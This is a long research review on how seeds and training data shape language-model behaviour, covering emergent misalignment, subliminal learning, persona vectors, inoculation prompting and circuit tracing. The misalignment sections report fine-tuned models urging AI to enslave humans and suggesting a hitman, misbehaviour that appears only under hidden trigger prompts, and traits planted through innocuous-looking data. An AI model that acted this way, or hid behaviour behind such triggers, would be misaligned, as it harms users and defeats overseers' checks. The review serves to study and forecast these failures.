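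*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) reports a similar pattern in next-token probabilities. Models trained with different seeds first became more alike and then less alike, and only the larger ones became more alike again. The models' predictions matched best for frequent words and function words such as "the".

A seed can also determine whether a model learns a skill at all. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using hundreds of seeds, and tested them on 40 digits. At many model sizes, the results formed two clusters, with some models able to do the longer sums and others mostly failing. An average would hide these clusters, since half the models scoring 90% and half scoring 0% would average 45%. As the models grew, the share of successful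 seeds rose gradually, but the most common score jumped. A sudden jump on a chart with one training run per size may therefore depend partly on which seeds the researchers used.

Zhao and colleagues also found the two clusters when they measured the loss, so the clusters were not just a result of marking answers right or wrong. Training large models hundreds of times would have cost too much, so they took finished Qwen2.5 models, randomised the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer, and trained them again with 80 seeds. The new training text was mostly news, with 10% from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The models with half a billion weights split into two groups. One scored near zero because it did not answer in the required format, and the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. All the models with 1.5 billion weights scored around 25% or more. The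 skill that depended on the seed was therefore largely the ability to answer in the required format.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside the PolyPythias models for the cause of differences between seeds. One task was to continue a sequence of numbers that had already appeared once. The models that learned this did so suddenly, at a point in training that depended on the seed, but some of the smaller models never learned it. At sizes of 160 million weights or more, the models from all ten seeds learned it.

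At the time of the jump, some parts of the network began to attend to the previous token, and others to the place in the earlier sequence from which to copy. Baherwani and colleagues took these attention patterns from a version of the model saved just after the jump and inserted them into one saved just before it, which gave the earlier version most of the skill. The larger models learned the patterns sooner, so the seed was less likely to prevent them from learning the skill before training ended.

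Most of the evidence for larger models comes from post-training, because full pretraining runs are expensive. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten runs of a model with seven billion weights, but its developers have not released the intermediate versions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports on a model with 35 billion weights that learned to reason in Greek. Across three post-training seeds, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.4 points, which was larger than the effect of any change to the data or recipe in the study. With only three runs, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7 points. All three models always reasoned in Greek, and their average reasoning length was between 132 and 152 words, but the share of responses without the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41%.

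Other tendencies hardly depend on the post-training seed. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) varied the balance of party-political views in the data for three models, and the models' answers exaggerated the imbalance with all three seeds. Training on preferences gave more consistent results than training on example answers. The pretraining seed may matter more, since *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) finds that models from the same pretraining run have much more similar weaknesses than models that share only a recipe.

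Together, these studies suggest that average scores, the order in which models learn, and tendencies that the data strongly encourage are fairly stable across seeds. Individual answers, behaviour on unusual inputs and skills that a model is barely large enough to learn are much less stable. A larger model may learn those skills with every seed, but there will probably be other skills that it learns only with some seeds.

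### The clock and the pizza

Two networks that give the same answers may still calculate them differently. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Clock and the Pizza* using modular addition, which is arithmetic on a clock face. On a clock, 8 + 6 = 2, because the count starts again after 12. They trained small transformers on a clock with 59 numbers, which has only 3,481 possible sums, so one can check every answer. The networks learned to arrange the numbers in circles, and the researchers described two ways of adding them. An ordinary clock, with 30 degrees between neighbouring numbers, is enough to show both.

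The "clock" procedure adds angles. The number 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180, which makes 420 degrees, or one full turn plus 60. The number at 60 degrees is 2. The network stores positions as coordinates instead of angles, so it has to multiply them, using rules such as

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

The "pizza" procedure finds the midpoint between the two numbers. For 8 and 6, the midpoint lies in the direction of 7. For 11 and 3, which also add up to 2, it lies in the opposite direction, towards 1. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 2 lie on one line through the centre, and every other answer has its own line. The network therefore only has to find which line the midpoint is on, like finding which slice of a pizza contains an olive. It can do this using absolute values, which are easy for a network to calculate, without multiplying the two inputs.

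If $a$ and $b$ are the two numbers, $c$ is a possible answer and $w$ is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the two procedures give $c$ the scores

$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

$$Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

The extra factor in the second formula makes the pizza less certain when the two numbers are far apart.

| Sum | Clock's score for the answer 2 | Pizza's score for the answer 2 |
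|---|---|---|
| 7 + 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 + 6 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 9 + 5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 + 4 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers 10 and 4, which add up to 2, are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle. The same is true of 11 and 5, which add up to 4, so the pizza procedure cannot distinguish the two sums. The networks solved this problem by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. When Zhong and colleagues restricted one network to a single circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right, compared with 91.4% with three circles. The pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in this network's scores on each circle, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

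This comparison does not isolate the effect of the random seed, because the pizza network had fixed attention that gave both numbers equal weight, whereas the clock network could learn how much weight to give each. However, Zhong and colleagues report that small changes in settings and starting weights can lead to different procedures.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues replied in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that both networks carry out the same abstract procedure. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one break a calculation into smaller ones. For example, one can work out 8 + 6 on a 12-hour clock from remainders. Dividing the sum by 3 leaves 2, so the answer must be 2, 5, 8 or 11. Dividing it by 4 also leaves 2, so the answer must be 2, 6 or 10. The answer is 2 because it is the only number on both lists.

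The number 59 is prime, so it does not split up in this way, but the networks do something similar. Each circle narrows the answer to numbers that lie close together on it. The circles arrange the numbers differently, so only the right answer fits all of them well. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of hours on the clock, and found this growth in trained networks. They also replaced the signals entering the networks' units with simple waves, which did not reduce accuracy in most settings they tried.

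They reply that networks can carry out the same procedure with differences in detail, just as programmers can implement one search method with different data structures. Whether two networks do the same thing then depends partly on how detailed the description is. But in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and found the same flat disc of midpoints in the clock network as in the pizza network. They concluded that the clock procedure is possible in theory but does not arise in practice. A network that received the two numbers through separate inputs formed a doughnut shape instead, so a network's design could still affect its internal geometry.

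The clock and the pizza are therefore weaker evidence than they first seemed that models learn different procedures. But both replies cover only modular addition, which has one right answer for every input and so leaves a model much less freedom than writing a letter does.

### Do networks converge on similar representations?

A representation is the set of activations that a network produces for an input. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that the representations of different networks become more alike as the networks grow, even if some process images and others process text. If this is right, very different recipes lead to similar representations, and the random seed should matter even less.

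Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some common measures of similarity inflate the scores of large networks. Many of these measures give even unrelated networks a positive score, which rises with the number of activations. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, so a high score by chance is more likely.

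Gröger and colleagues corrected for both problems by shuffling the inputs, so that the activations for one text in the first network were paired with those for a different text in the second. If $T$ is the real score and $c$ is a threshold that shuffled scores rarely exceed, the corrected score is

$$\frac{T - c}{1 - c}$$

or zero if $T$ is below $c$. A raw similarity of 0.4 with a threshold of 0.3 becomes 0.14. After this correction, the growth in similarity with size largely disappeared for measures that compare the whole arrangement of the data. It remained for a measure that checks whether two networks give each input the same nearest neighbours, though the distances to those neighbours did not match.

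Two networks can give the same inputs the same nearest neighbours but put different distances between them. Suppose one network places "Dear Sir", "Dear Madam" and "Hi there" at 0, 1 and 5 on a line, and another places them at 0, 1 and 2.5. Each greeting has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, but "Hi there" is much closer to the formal greetings in the second.

Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks agree only about local neighbourhoods. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objected that this comparison had changed two things at once, because the local measure checked which items were related, while the global ones depended on numerical values such as distances. The paper therefore added a global measure that compares which inputs are linked and ignores the distances between them. For each model, it connects all the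 inputs with the shortest possible network of links, then counts how many links the two models share. In the greetings example, both models link "Dear Sir" to "Dear Madam" and "Dear Madam" to "Hi there".

With this measure, larger models agreed more closely on the global structure too. When You and colleagues also required the distances to match, agreement weakened at both scales, and it rose less with model size as the requirement became stricter. Networks therefore seem to converge on which things belong together, but much less on how far apart they are.

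These two studies compared different models, not several seeds of one recipe. *Logic Before Language* (2026) reports that three training runs with different seeds had almost the same pattern of similarity between layers, with a correlation above 0.99. Van der Wal and colleagues trained small classifiers to read properties such as parts of speech and sentiment from their models' activations, and the classifiers worked about equally well for every seed. Yet these models often answered individual test questions differently, so networks can represent much the same information and still behave differently.

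## Can a developer tell from the data what a model will learn?

OpenAI found the likely source of its goblins only after they had spread through several models. It would be more useful to predict a model's behaviour by reading the data before training. Researchers test whether this is possible by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small dataset. They know every example in that dataset, so they cannot attribute a surprising result to data they had not seen.

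### Emergent misalignment

The best-known surprise of this kind dates from February 2025. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) restate it in *Nature* and add new experiments. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help. Every answer consisted only of code with a security hole, without a comment or warning. The code in one answer copied a file and then gave everyone on the computer permission to change it.

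The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code in more than 80% of new programming tasks, as expected. But it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. It said that AI should enslave humans, and it advised a user who was fed up with her husband to consider hiring a hitman. On eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to people. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. For GPT-4.1, a newer model, the rate after fine-tuning was about 50%.

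Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. They found almost none of it in weaker models, so a cheap trial on one of them would have given a developer little warning. It also appeared in a model that had only been pretrained, which means it doesn't depend on how companies train their assistants.

Three control experiments narrowed down the cause. In the first, the researchers trained the model on secure code written in response to the same requests. In the second, they trained it to comply with harmful requests. In the third, they kept the insecure code but changed the requests, so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class about security. None of these models became misaligned in the same way as the model in the main experiment.

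### The same code with a different request

The teaching experiment is the most informative because it used the same answers that had caused the misalignment, so their content cannot explain the difference in results. Betley and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the intention the answers imply. An assistant seems malicious if it slips a security hole into a customer's program, but helpful if it writes the same code for a teacher.

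A small calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a model's answers come from a mixture of two characters, a helpful one with a weight of 99% and a malicious one with a weight of 1%. When nobody has asked for insecure code, the helpful character writes it 1% of the time and the malicious one 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, one insecure answer in the training data raises the weight of the malicious character to 48%, and a second raises it to 99%. When a teacher asks for insecure code, both characters write it 90% of the time, so an insecure answer favours neither and the weights do not change.

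Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) repeated the control in *Conditional misalignment*, and it held up only partly. GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on the teaching data with seven different seeds, gave almost no misaligned answers to the eight standard questions. But when the researchers made the questions resemble the training requests, by adding a sentence about preparing materials for a class and a note that the purpose was legitimate, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. With the same wording, the rate stayed near zero for models trained on secure code and for GPT-4o trained on the teaching data (0.3%). In GPT-4.1, at least, the innocent request had limited the misalignment to prompts resembling the training data instead of preventing it.

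Diluting bad data with good data can also produce a model that does well on standard questions but misbehaves in other contexts. After fine-tuning on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions. The rate was 22.3% when a hidden instruction told the model to format its answers as a Python program. Models released by companies can also carry habits into the wrong context. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) describes an automatic search that found such errors in all seven models tested, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1.

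### Harmless examples with broad effects

The intention hypothesis is harder to apply when the examples are harmless. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on unusual tastes in art, music and literature. In one training example, the assistant says it likes out-of-tune recorder solos. The model became misaligned, but a model trained on popular tastes did not. Tan and colleagues propose that the model somehow perceives malice in the odd tastes. That may be right, but few people would have guessed beforehand that recorder solos imply malice, so the hypothesis is more useful for explaining this result than it would have been for predicting it.

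Dubiński and colleagues describe another experiment from 2025, which trained a model on about 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers that fitted the biography of Adolf Hitler, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. The 90 questions all asked for the same unusual answer format, and when a later question used that format, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. An answer such as the one about Wagner doesn't identify Hitler by itself. The pattern appears only when the answers are taken together, so a reviewer who checked the examples one by one could have passed them all.

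Less extreme material can also have this effect. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned a model on 200 dry economics questions with left-leaning or right-leaning answers. Its answers then shifted in the same political direction on subjects far from economics.

### Subliminal learning

In all these cases a careful reader could at least connect the data with the result afterwards, but in 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported a case where no reader could. They gave one model, the teacher, a hidden instruction to love a certain animal and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. A program discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators. They then fine-tuned the student, a fresh copy of the same model without the hidden instruction, on the remaining lists, and it often named the same animal as its favourite. They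 called this subliminal learning.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with 10,000 lists for each animal and a version of Qwen2.5 with seven billion weights. They asked each student 50 questions about its preferences, 100 times each. Before fine-tuning, 8.9% of the answers mentioned wolves. After fine-tuning on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, up to 50.4% did when a standard instruction in both training and testing called the model Qwen, and up to 97.9% did when it called the model ChatGPT.

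In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that the numbers carry information about a direction in the teacher's activations. They computed this direction by averaging the teacher's activations with and without the hidden instruction and subtracting one average from the other. Adding it to the activations of a model with no instruction had much the same effect as the instruction itself. When they removed it from the teacher while it was writing its numbers, the students acquired almost none of the preference. In students trained on the unmodified teacher's numbers, fine-tuning had shifted the activations in nearly the same direction.

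### The argument from a single update

A short derivation shows why text about anything at all can pass on a trait. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, give a version for the case where a small vector $\Delta_T$, added to the teacher's activations, produces the trait. The student starts without such a vector and learns one. Adding $\Delta_T$ changes the scores of the possible next tokens by about $J\Delta_T$, where the table $J$ records how each score responds to each activation. A second table, $\Lambda$, converts changes in scores into changes in probabilities. The gap between the teacher's probabilities and the student's is the student's error, and backpropagation multiplies this error by $J^{\top}$. The student's first update therefore points along

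$$F\Delta_T, \qquad F = J^{\top}\Lambda J$$

averaged over the training text. The overlap between this update and the trait is $\Delta_T^{\top}F\Delta_T$, which is never negative. It is positive whenever the trait changes the probabilities of the numbers at all. Apart from chance errors, a small first step therefore cannot move the student away from the trait, even if the text never mentions it.

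The derivation assumes that teacher and student have the same $J$, which is true if they start as the same model. In a different model, the same small changes in the probabilities of numbers correspond to directions with different meanings. Blank and colleagues checked this with OLMo and Qwen. Adding Qwen's direction for a trait to Qwen made Qwen better at predicting Qwen's numbers, but adding OLMo's direction for the same trait to OLMo made OLMo worse at predicting them.

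The first update may still point far from the direction of the trait. Suppose the trait has a component of 1 in a direction that strongly affects the numbers and a component of 3 in a direction that hardly affects them, and the corresponding entries of $F$ are 1 and 0.01. The update then has components of 1 and 0.03, so it points about 70 degrees away from the trait. Further updates correct this, because the first component soon reaches its target while the second keeps growing. With a learning rate of 0.5, the student has learned all of the first component and 92% of the second after 500 updates.

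Chen and colleagues confirmed this pattern in trained models. When the student was trained on the teacher's full probabilities, a few hundred lists were enough to recover the trait almost exactly. When it was trained only on the numbers the teacher sampled, tens of thousands of lists gave a worse result, because the later updates also magnify the chance errors in those samples. A few hundred lists therefore contain the trait, and the rest average out the noise.

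### How general is subliminal learning?

Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. Most studies of open models use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and adds an adjustment built from two small tables. The rank limits how complex the adjustment can be. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a rank-8 adjustment has 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full table. The effect was strongest at middle ranks and disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights. It also depended on the hidden instruction during the test, as the results for wolves show.

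| Instruction during the test | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training (the model is Qwen) | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 22.0% |
| None | 11.4% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 10.7% |
| The model is ChatGPT | 16.8% | 18.8% | 19.9% | 15.5% |

Blank and colleagues found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, or in any model when the trait was a liking for dolphins. They saw the effect only with low-rank training and a learning rule that scales each weight's update separately. With plain gradient descent, a few very large gradients outweighed those that carried the trait. So the same 10,000 lists may or may not teach a model to like wolves, depending on the training settings.

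Even if the effect is an artefact of low-rank fine-tuning, it matters because that method is common. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, whose training method OpenAI does not publish. A related effect also passes between different models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) takes ordinary pairs of preferred and rejected answers and keeps those for which an instruction such as "You are extremely sycophantic" most increases a model's preference for the preferred answer. Training on these pairs makes other models more sycophantic too.

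### Persona features and persona vectors

If an unwanted trait corresponds to a direction in the activations, a developer could monitor that direction for early signs of the trait. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features, only a few of which are active at a time. Of 2.1 million features in GPT-4o, one was especially effective at controlling misalignment. In ordinary text it responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed them.

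Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, because web text is full of them. Fine-tuning on bad advice then strengthens a character who would give such advice, since this lowers the loss, and the model takes on the character's other habits too. The same reasoning fits the teaching experiment, in which the model can already predict the insecure code well by imitating a helpful character.

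The toxic persona feature also gave an early warning. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad examples. Their tests showed misalignment once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad, but the feature was already more active at 5%. Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained on only 5% insecure code gave misaligned answers when they had to write in a programming format, so the feature may have detected a real problem that the standard questions missed. But this warning comes only after fine-tuning, and Wang and colleagues already knew which misbehaviour to look for when they chose the feature.

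Persona vectors, which researchers working with Anthropic introduced in the same year, can give a forecast before any fine-tuning. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method can automatically extract the direction matching a trait from a model, given only a description of the trait. Projecting an activation onto this direction measures how far the activation points that way. The projection just before the model starts its reply predicts how strongly the reply will show the trait.

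To screen a dataset, one compares its answers with those the model would have given anyway:

$$\Delta P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(a(x_i, y_i) - a(x_i, y_i')\big)\cdot v$$

Here $v$ is the persona vector scaled to length 1, $y_i$ is the training answer to prompt $x_i$, $y_i'$ is the model's own answer, and $a$ averages the activations over an answer. If the training answers have an average projection of 3 on the direction for flattery and the model's own answers have 1, then $\Delta P$ is 2, and fine-tuning should make the model more flattering. If the model's own answers also average 3, then $\Delta P$ is 0, and fine-tuning should change its flattery little, even though the data contain just as much of it. A developer therefore needs the model's own answers as well as the training data to make this forecast.

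However, text that activates a persona feature does not always teach a model the persona. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated such features in four open models. They found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these stories did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same material did. So the form of the examples, or some quality of machine-written text, mattered as well as the subject.

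Vetter and colleagues found that how far fine-tuning shifted a feature did not indicate whether that feature could cause misalignment. They tested about 30 promising features in each model, and only a fifth of them could cause it. The most powerful feature, in Gemma 3, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice.

### Changing the lesson with an instruction

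Tan and colleagues showed that a developer can change what a model learns without changing the answers in its training data. They trained GPT-4.1 on school mathematics problems with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and it learned both habits. They then added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and removed it for the test. The model trained this way answered in English, still often in capitals. When the added instruction was about capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish with normal letters.

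They call this inoculation prompting, and argue that it works because the instruction makes the data less surprising to the model. If the model expects English and gives the first Spanish word a probability of 0.01, training pushes that word's score up with a strength of 1 − 0.01, or 0.99. If the instruction has raised that probability to 0.95, the push is only 0.05, so the weights change little. The instruction doesn't make the capitals more likely, so the model still has to learn those. Adding a persona vector to the activations during fine-tuning works for a similar reason, because the vector supplies a shift that the model would otherwise have to learn.

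The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from both insecure code and unpopular tastes. A similarly worded instruction that did not describe the bad behaviour did not reduce it. Tan and colleagues think the requests in the teaching experiment worked the same way, by making the insecure code unsurprising.

The method has the same weakness as the teaching experiment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction about being evil, and it then gave misaligned answers when told in testing that it was "a maximally truth-seeking AI". They trained other models on the Hitler data with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of these models hardly ever called themselves Hitler without an instruction, but many did so again when told never to adopt unexpected characters, because that instruction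 shared enough words with the original.

### The newest forecasts

Blank and colleagues predicted which traits would pass from teacher to student before they trained any students. For 16 animals, they added the teacher's direction to the original model and measured how often the model then named the animal. In Qwen, the correlation between this rate and the trained student's preference was 0.75. Adding the direction had no effect for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, and the students did not learn to like those animals. Contrary to the prediction, students did not learn the preference for peacocks at first, but they did when they trained for longer.

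*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) makes a similar forecast for facts. It measures how easily a linear formula can read a relation, such as that between a country and its capital, from a model's activations. Across 11 models and 70 relations, this measure predicted how well a model would generalise new knowledge built on the relation, and was a better predictor than the model's ability to recall the facts. In one model, the correlation between the measure and generalisation was 0.93.

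The most general result so far concerns how far a behaviour spreads. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice in one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often they gave unsafe advice in another, such as home repairs. They did the same with sycophantic answers. For each pair of subjects, the results lay close to one line,

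$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{new}}) = \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

where the two values of $p$ are the rates in the new subject and the trained one. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If $\alpha$ is −0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.8, a model that gives unsafe medical advice half the time will give unsafe advice on repairs 31% of the time. At 84% for medicine, the figure for repairs is 62%.

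Changing the learning rate or the length of training moved models along the line but hardly changed the line, so these settings reduced the spread only by making the model learn less. Training only the last three layers gave a flatter line for unsafe advice, and nobody yet knows why. When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the lines to four models and predicted the fifth, the median $R^2$ (1 is a perfect prediction) was 0.94 for sycophancy but 0.67 for unsafe advice. For one pair of subjects, Olmo 3 had a slope of 0.16, while the other models had slopes of 0.39 to 0.66.

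These forecasts require other fine-tuned models to fit the line for each pair of subjects. They also require the new model's rate in the trained subject, which one can measure only after fine-tuning. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) avoids a full run by combining statistics about the dataset with a short trial run. In more than 1,300 fine-tuning runs on one Qwen model, the method predicted performance better than earlier methods did. It forecasts how well the model will do its task, but not what else the model will learn.

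### Data, theory or description?

The researchers had every training example in these experiments, so missing data can't explain the surprises. The first problem was how the data was described. "Insecure code" and "lists of numbers" are accurate labels for a human reader, but they leave out how likely the model already was to give those answers and in which direction training on them would push it. Descriptions that include the model have worked better, as the forecasts for animals and for persona vectors show. Subliminal learning is the clearest example, because training on the same numbers can make one model favour wolves and have no such effect on another. Even a complete description of the numbers would therefore not be enough to predict the result.

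The second obstacle is that the theory is incomplete. The one-step argument explains why a trait can pass through unrelated text, but not why the cat trait transfers best at rank 8 and the eagle trait at rank 64, or why unsafe advice spreads less from the last layers. For now, researchers have to measure these effects case by case.

Most of the forecasts also require somebody to think of the trait first. A developer who thinks of flattery can check whether a dataset will make a model more flattering, but few would have thought to check for goblins. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* describes a method that instead starts from the training data and searches for an instruction that would account for them. On the preference pairs selected for sycophancy or malice, the method recovered instructions that described the hidden trait. But researchers had planted those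 traits deliberately, and a real dataset may contain many weaker ones at once.

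## What does examining the inside of the network add?

A model's training data may contain millions of sums, but a list of them would not show how the model adds. There are only 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, so a model could memorise every answer. It could instead learn the school method of adding the last digits and carrying the one. It would predict the answers equally well either way. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue more generally, in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, that knowing a network was trained to predict the next token reveals little about how it does so. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by examining the trained network.

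*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed examinations of a network's inner workings. It traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, adds numbers, plans rhymes and declines to answer questions. The method comes from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). Much stronger models have since replaced Claude 3.5 Haiku, but researchers still use and criticise the method.

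### From neurons to features

Neurons, the single units inside a layer, are hard to interpret individually because most respond to several unrelated things. One likely reason is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. For example, two neurons can represent three features if each feature is a direction on a flat surface, 120 degrees from the other two. When the first feature has a strength of 1, a measurement along either of the other directions gives −0.5. Networks commonly replace negative numbers with zero, which removes this interference. The arrangement works well as long as few features are active at once.

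To separate the features, Ameisen and colleagues trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder. It reads the model's activations at each layer, converts them into a much longer list of feature strengths, and uses these to predict the output of the original neurons. Its training minimises

$$\sum_{\ell}\left\|\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}-\mathbf{y}^{\ell}\right\|^{2}+\lambda S$$

where $\mathbf{y}^{\ell}$ is the real output of the neurons in layer $\ell$ and $\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}$ is the prediction. The penalty $S$ grows with the number and strength of the active features, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. Because of this penalty, few features are active at a time. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active for each token.

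Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it, which can mislead them. One feature that Ameisen and colleagues studied stood for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They at first thought it stood for sums ending in 5, because a 5 usually came next in the text.

Even a correct label does not show that the network uses the feature. Beckmann and Queloz describe a stronger test, called steering, which changes the feature's activation to see how the output changes. Anthropic researchers did this in 2024 with a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When they fixed the feature's strength at ten times its normal maximum, the model generated claims that it was the bridge. Features differ in how much they affect the output. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports a preliminary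 result that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether it will steer the model.

### Tracing and testing a circuit

To see how features produce an answer, researchers substitute the transcoder's features for the model's neurons and run a single prompt. They then calculate how much each feature contributes to each later one:

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the strength of the earlier feature and $w_{s\to t}$ is the weight of its connection to the later one. If two earlier features have strengths of 2 and 1 and connection weights of 3 and −1, they contribute 6 and −1, so the later feature receives a total of 5.

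Together, these contributions form an attribution graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a program removes the least important parts. This typically removes nine-tenths of the features and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by a fifth. Researchers then group related features by hand. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) shows that language models can do some of this work, although it tested only one model on a limited set of tasks.

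The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, researchers change features in the original and check the output. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answers "Austin". The graph showed one path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and another directly from Dallas to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", which a memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not explain.

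The same method showed that Haiku can plan ahead, even though its pretraining objective scores one token at a time. Given a first line of verse ending in "grab it", the model activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before it began the second line, which it ended with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the line ended in "habit" instead. They found planning features like these in only about half of the poems they examined. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) applied circuit tracing to open Qwen-3 models and found that this kind of planning emerges as models get larger.

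### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues found that when Haiku adds 36 and 59, it estimates the size of the answer and works out its last digit at the same time. It doesn't use a memorised list of all the answers or the method taught in school. On one path, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. On the other, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for sums ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The estimate can therefore be wrong by almost 5 without changing the answer.

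The last-digit path depends on "lookup" features, each of which responds to a particular pair of digits, such as 6 and 9. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the network needs an intermediate step of this kind. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose a single feature had to detect every sum equal to 5, with the first number $x$ contributing $f(x)$ and the second number $y$ contributing $g(y)$. Then

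$$[f(1)+g(4)]+[f(2)+g(3)]=[f(1)+g(3)]+[f(2)+g(4)]$$

If both totals on the left exceed the threshold, at least one total on the right must exceed it too. The feature would therefore also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5.

To test the two paths, the researchers reversed the sign of selected features in the original model.

| Features reversed | Result |
|---|---|
| First number ends in 6 | The model answers 98 |
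| Second number ends in 9 | The model answers 91 |
| Lookup for 6 and 9 | Answers spread over a range of 5 |
| Approximate size of either number | The size path weakens, but the last-digit path hardly changes |

The answer 98 keeps the correct tens digit and has the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, reversing the features for the 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues therefore warn against reading too much into the exact digits. The experiments support the claim that the two paths are separate more strongly than the claim that either path works exactly as described.

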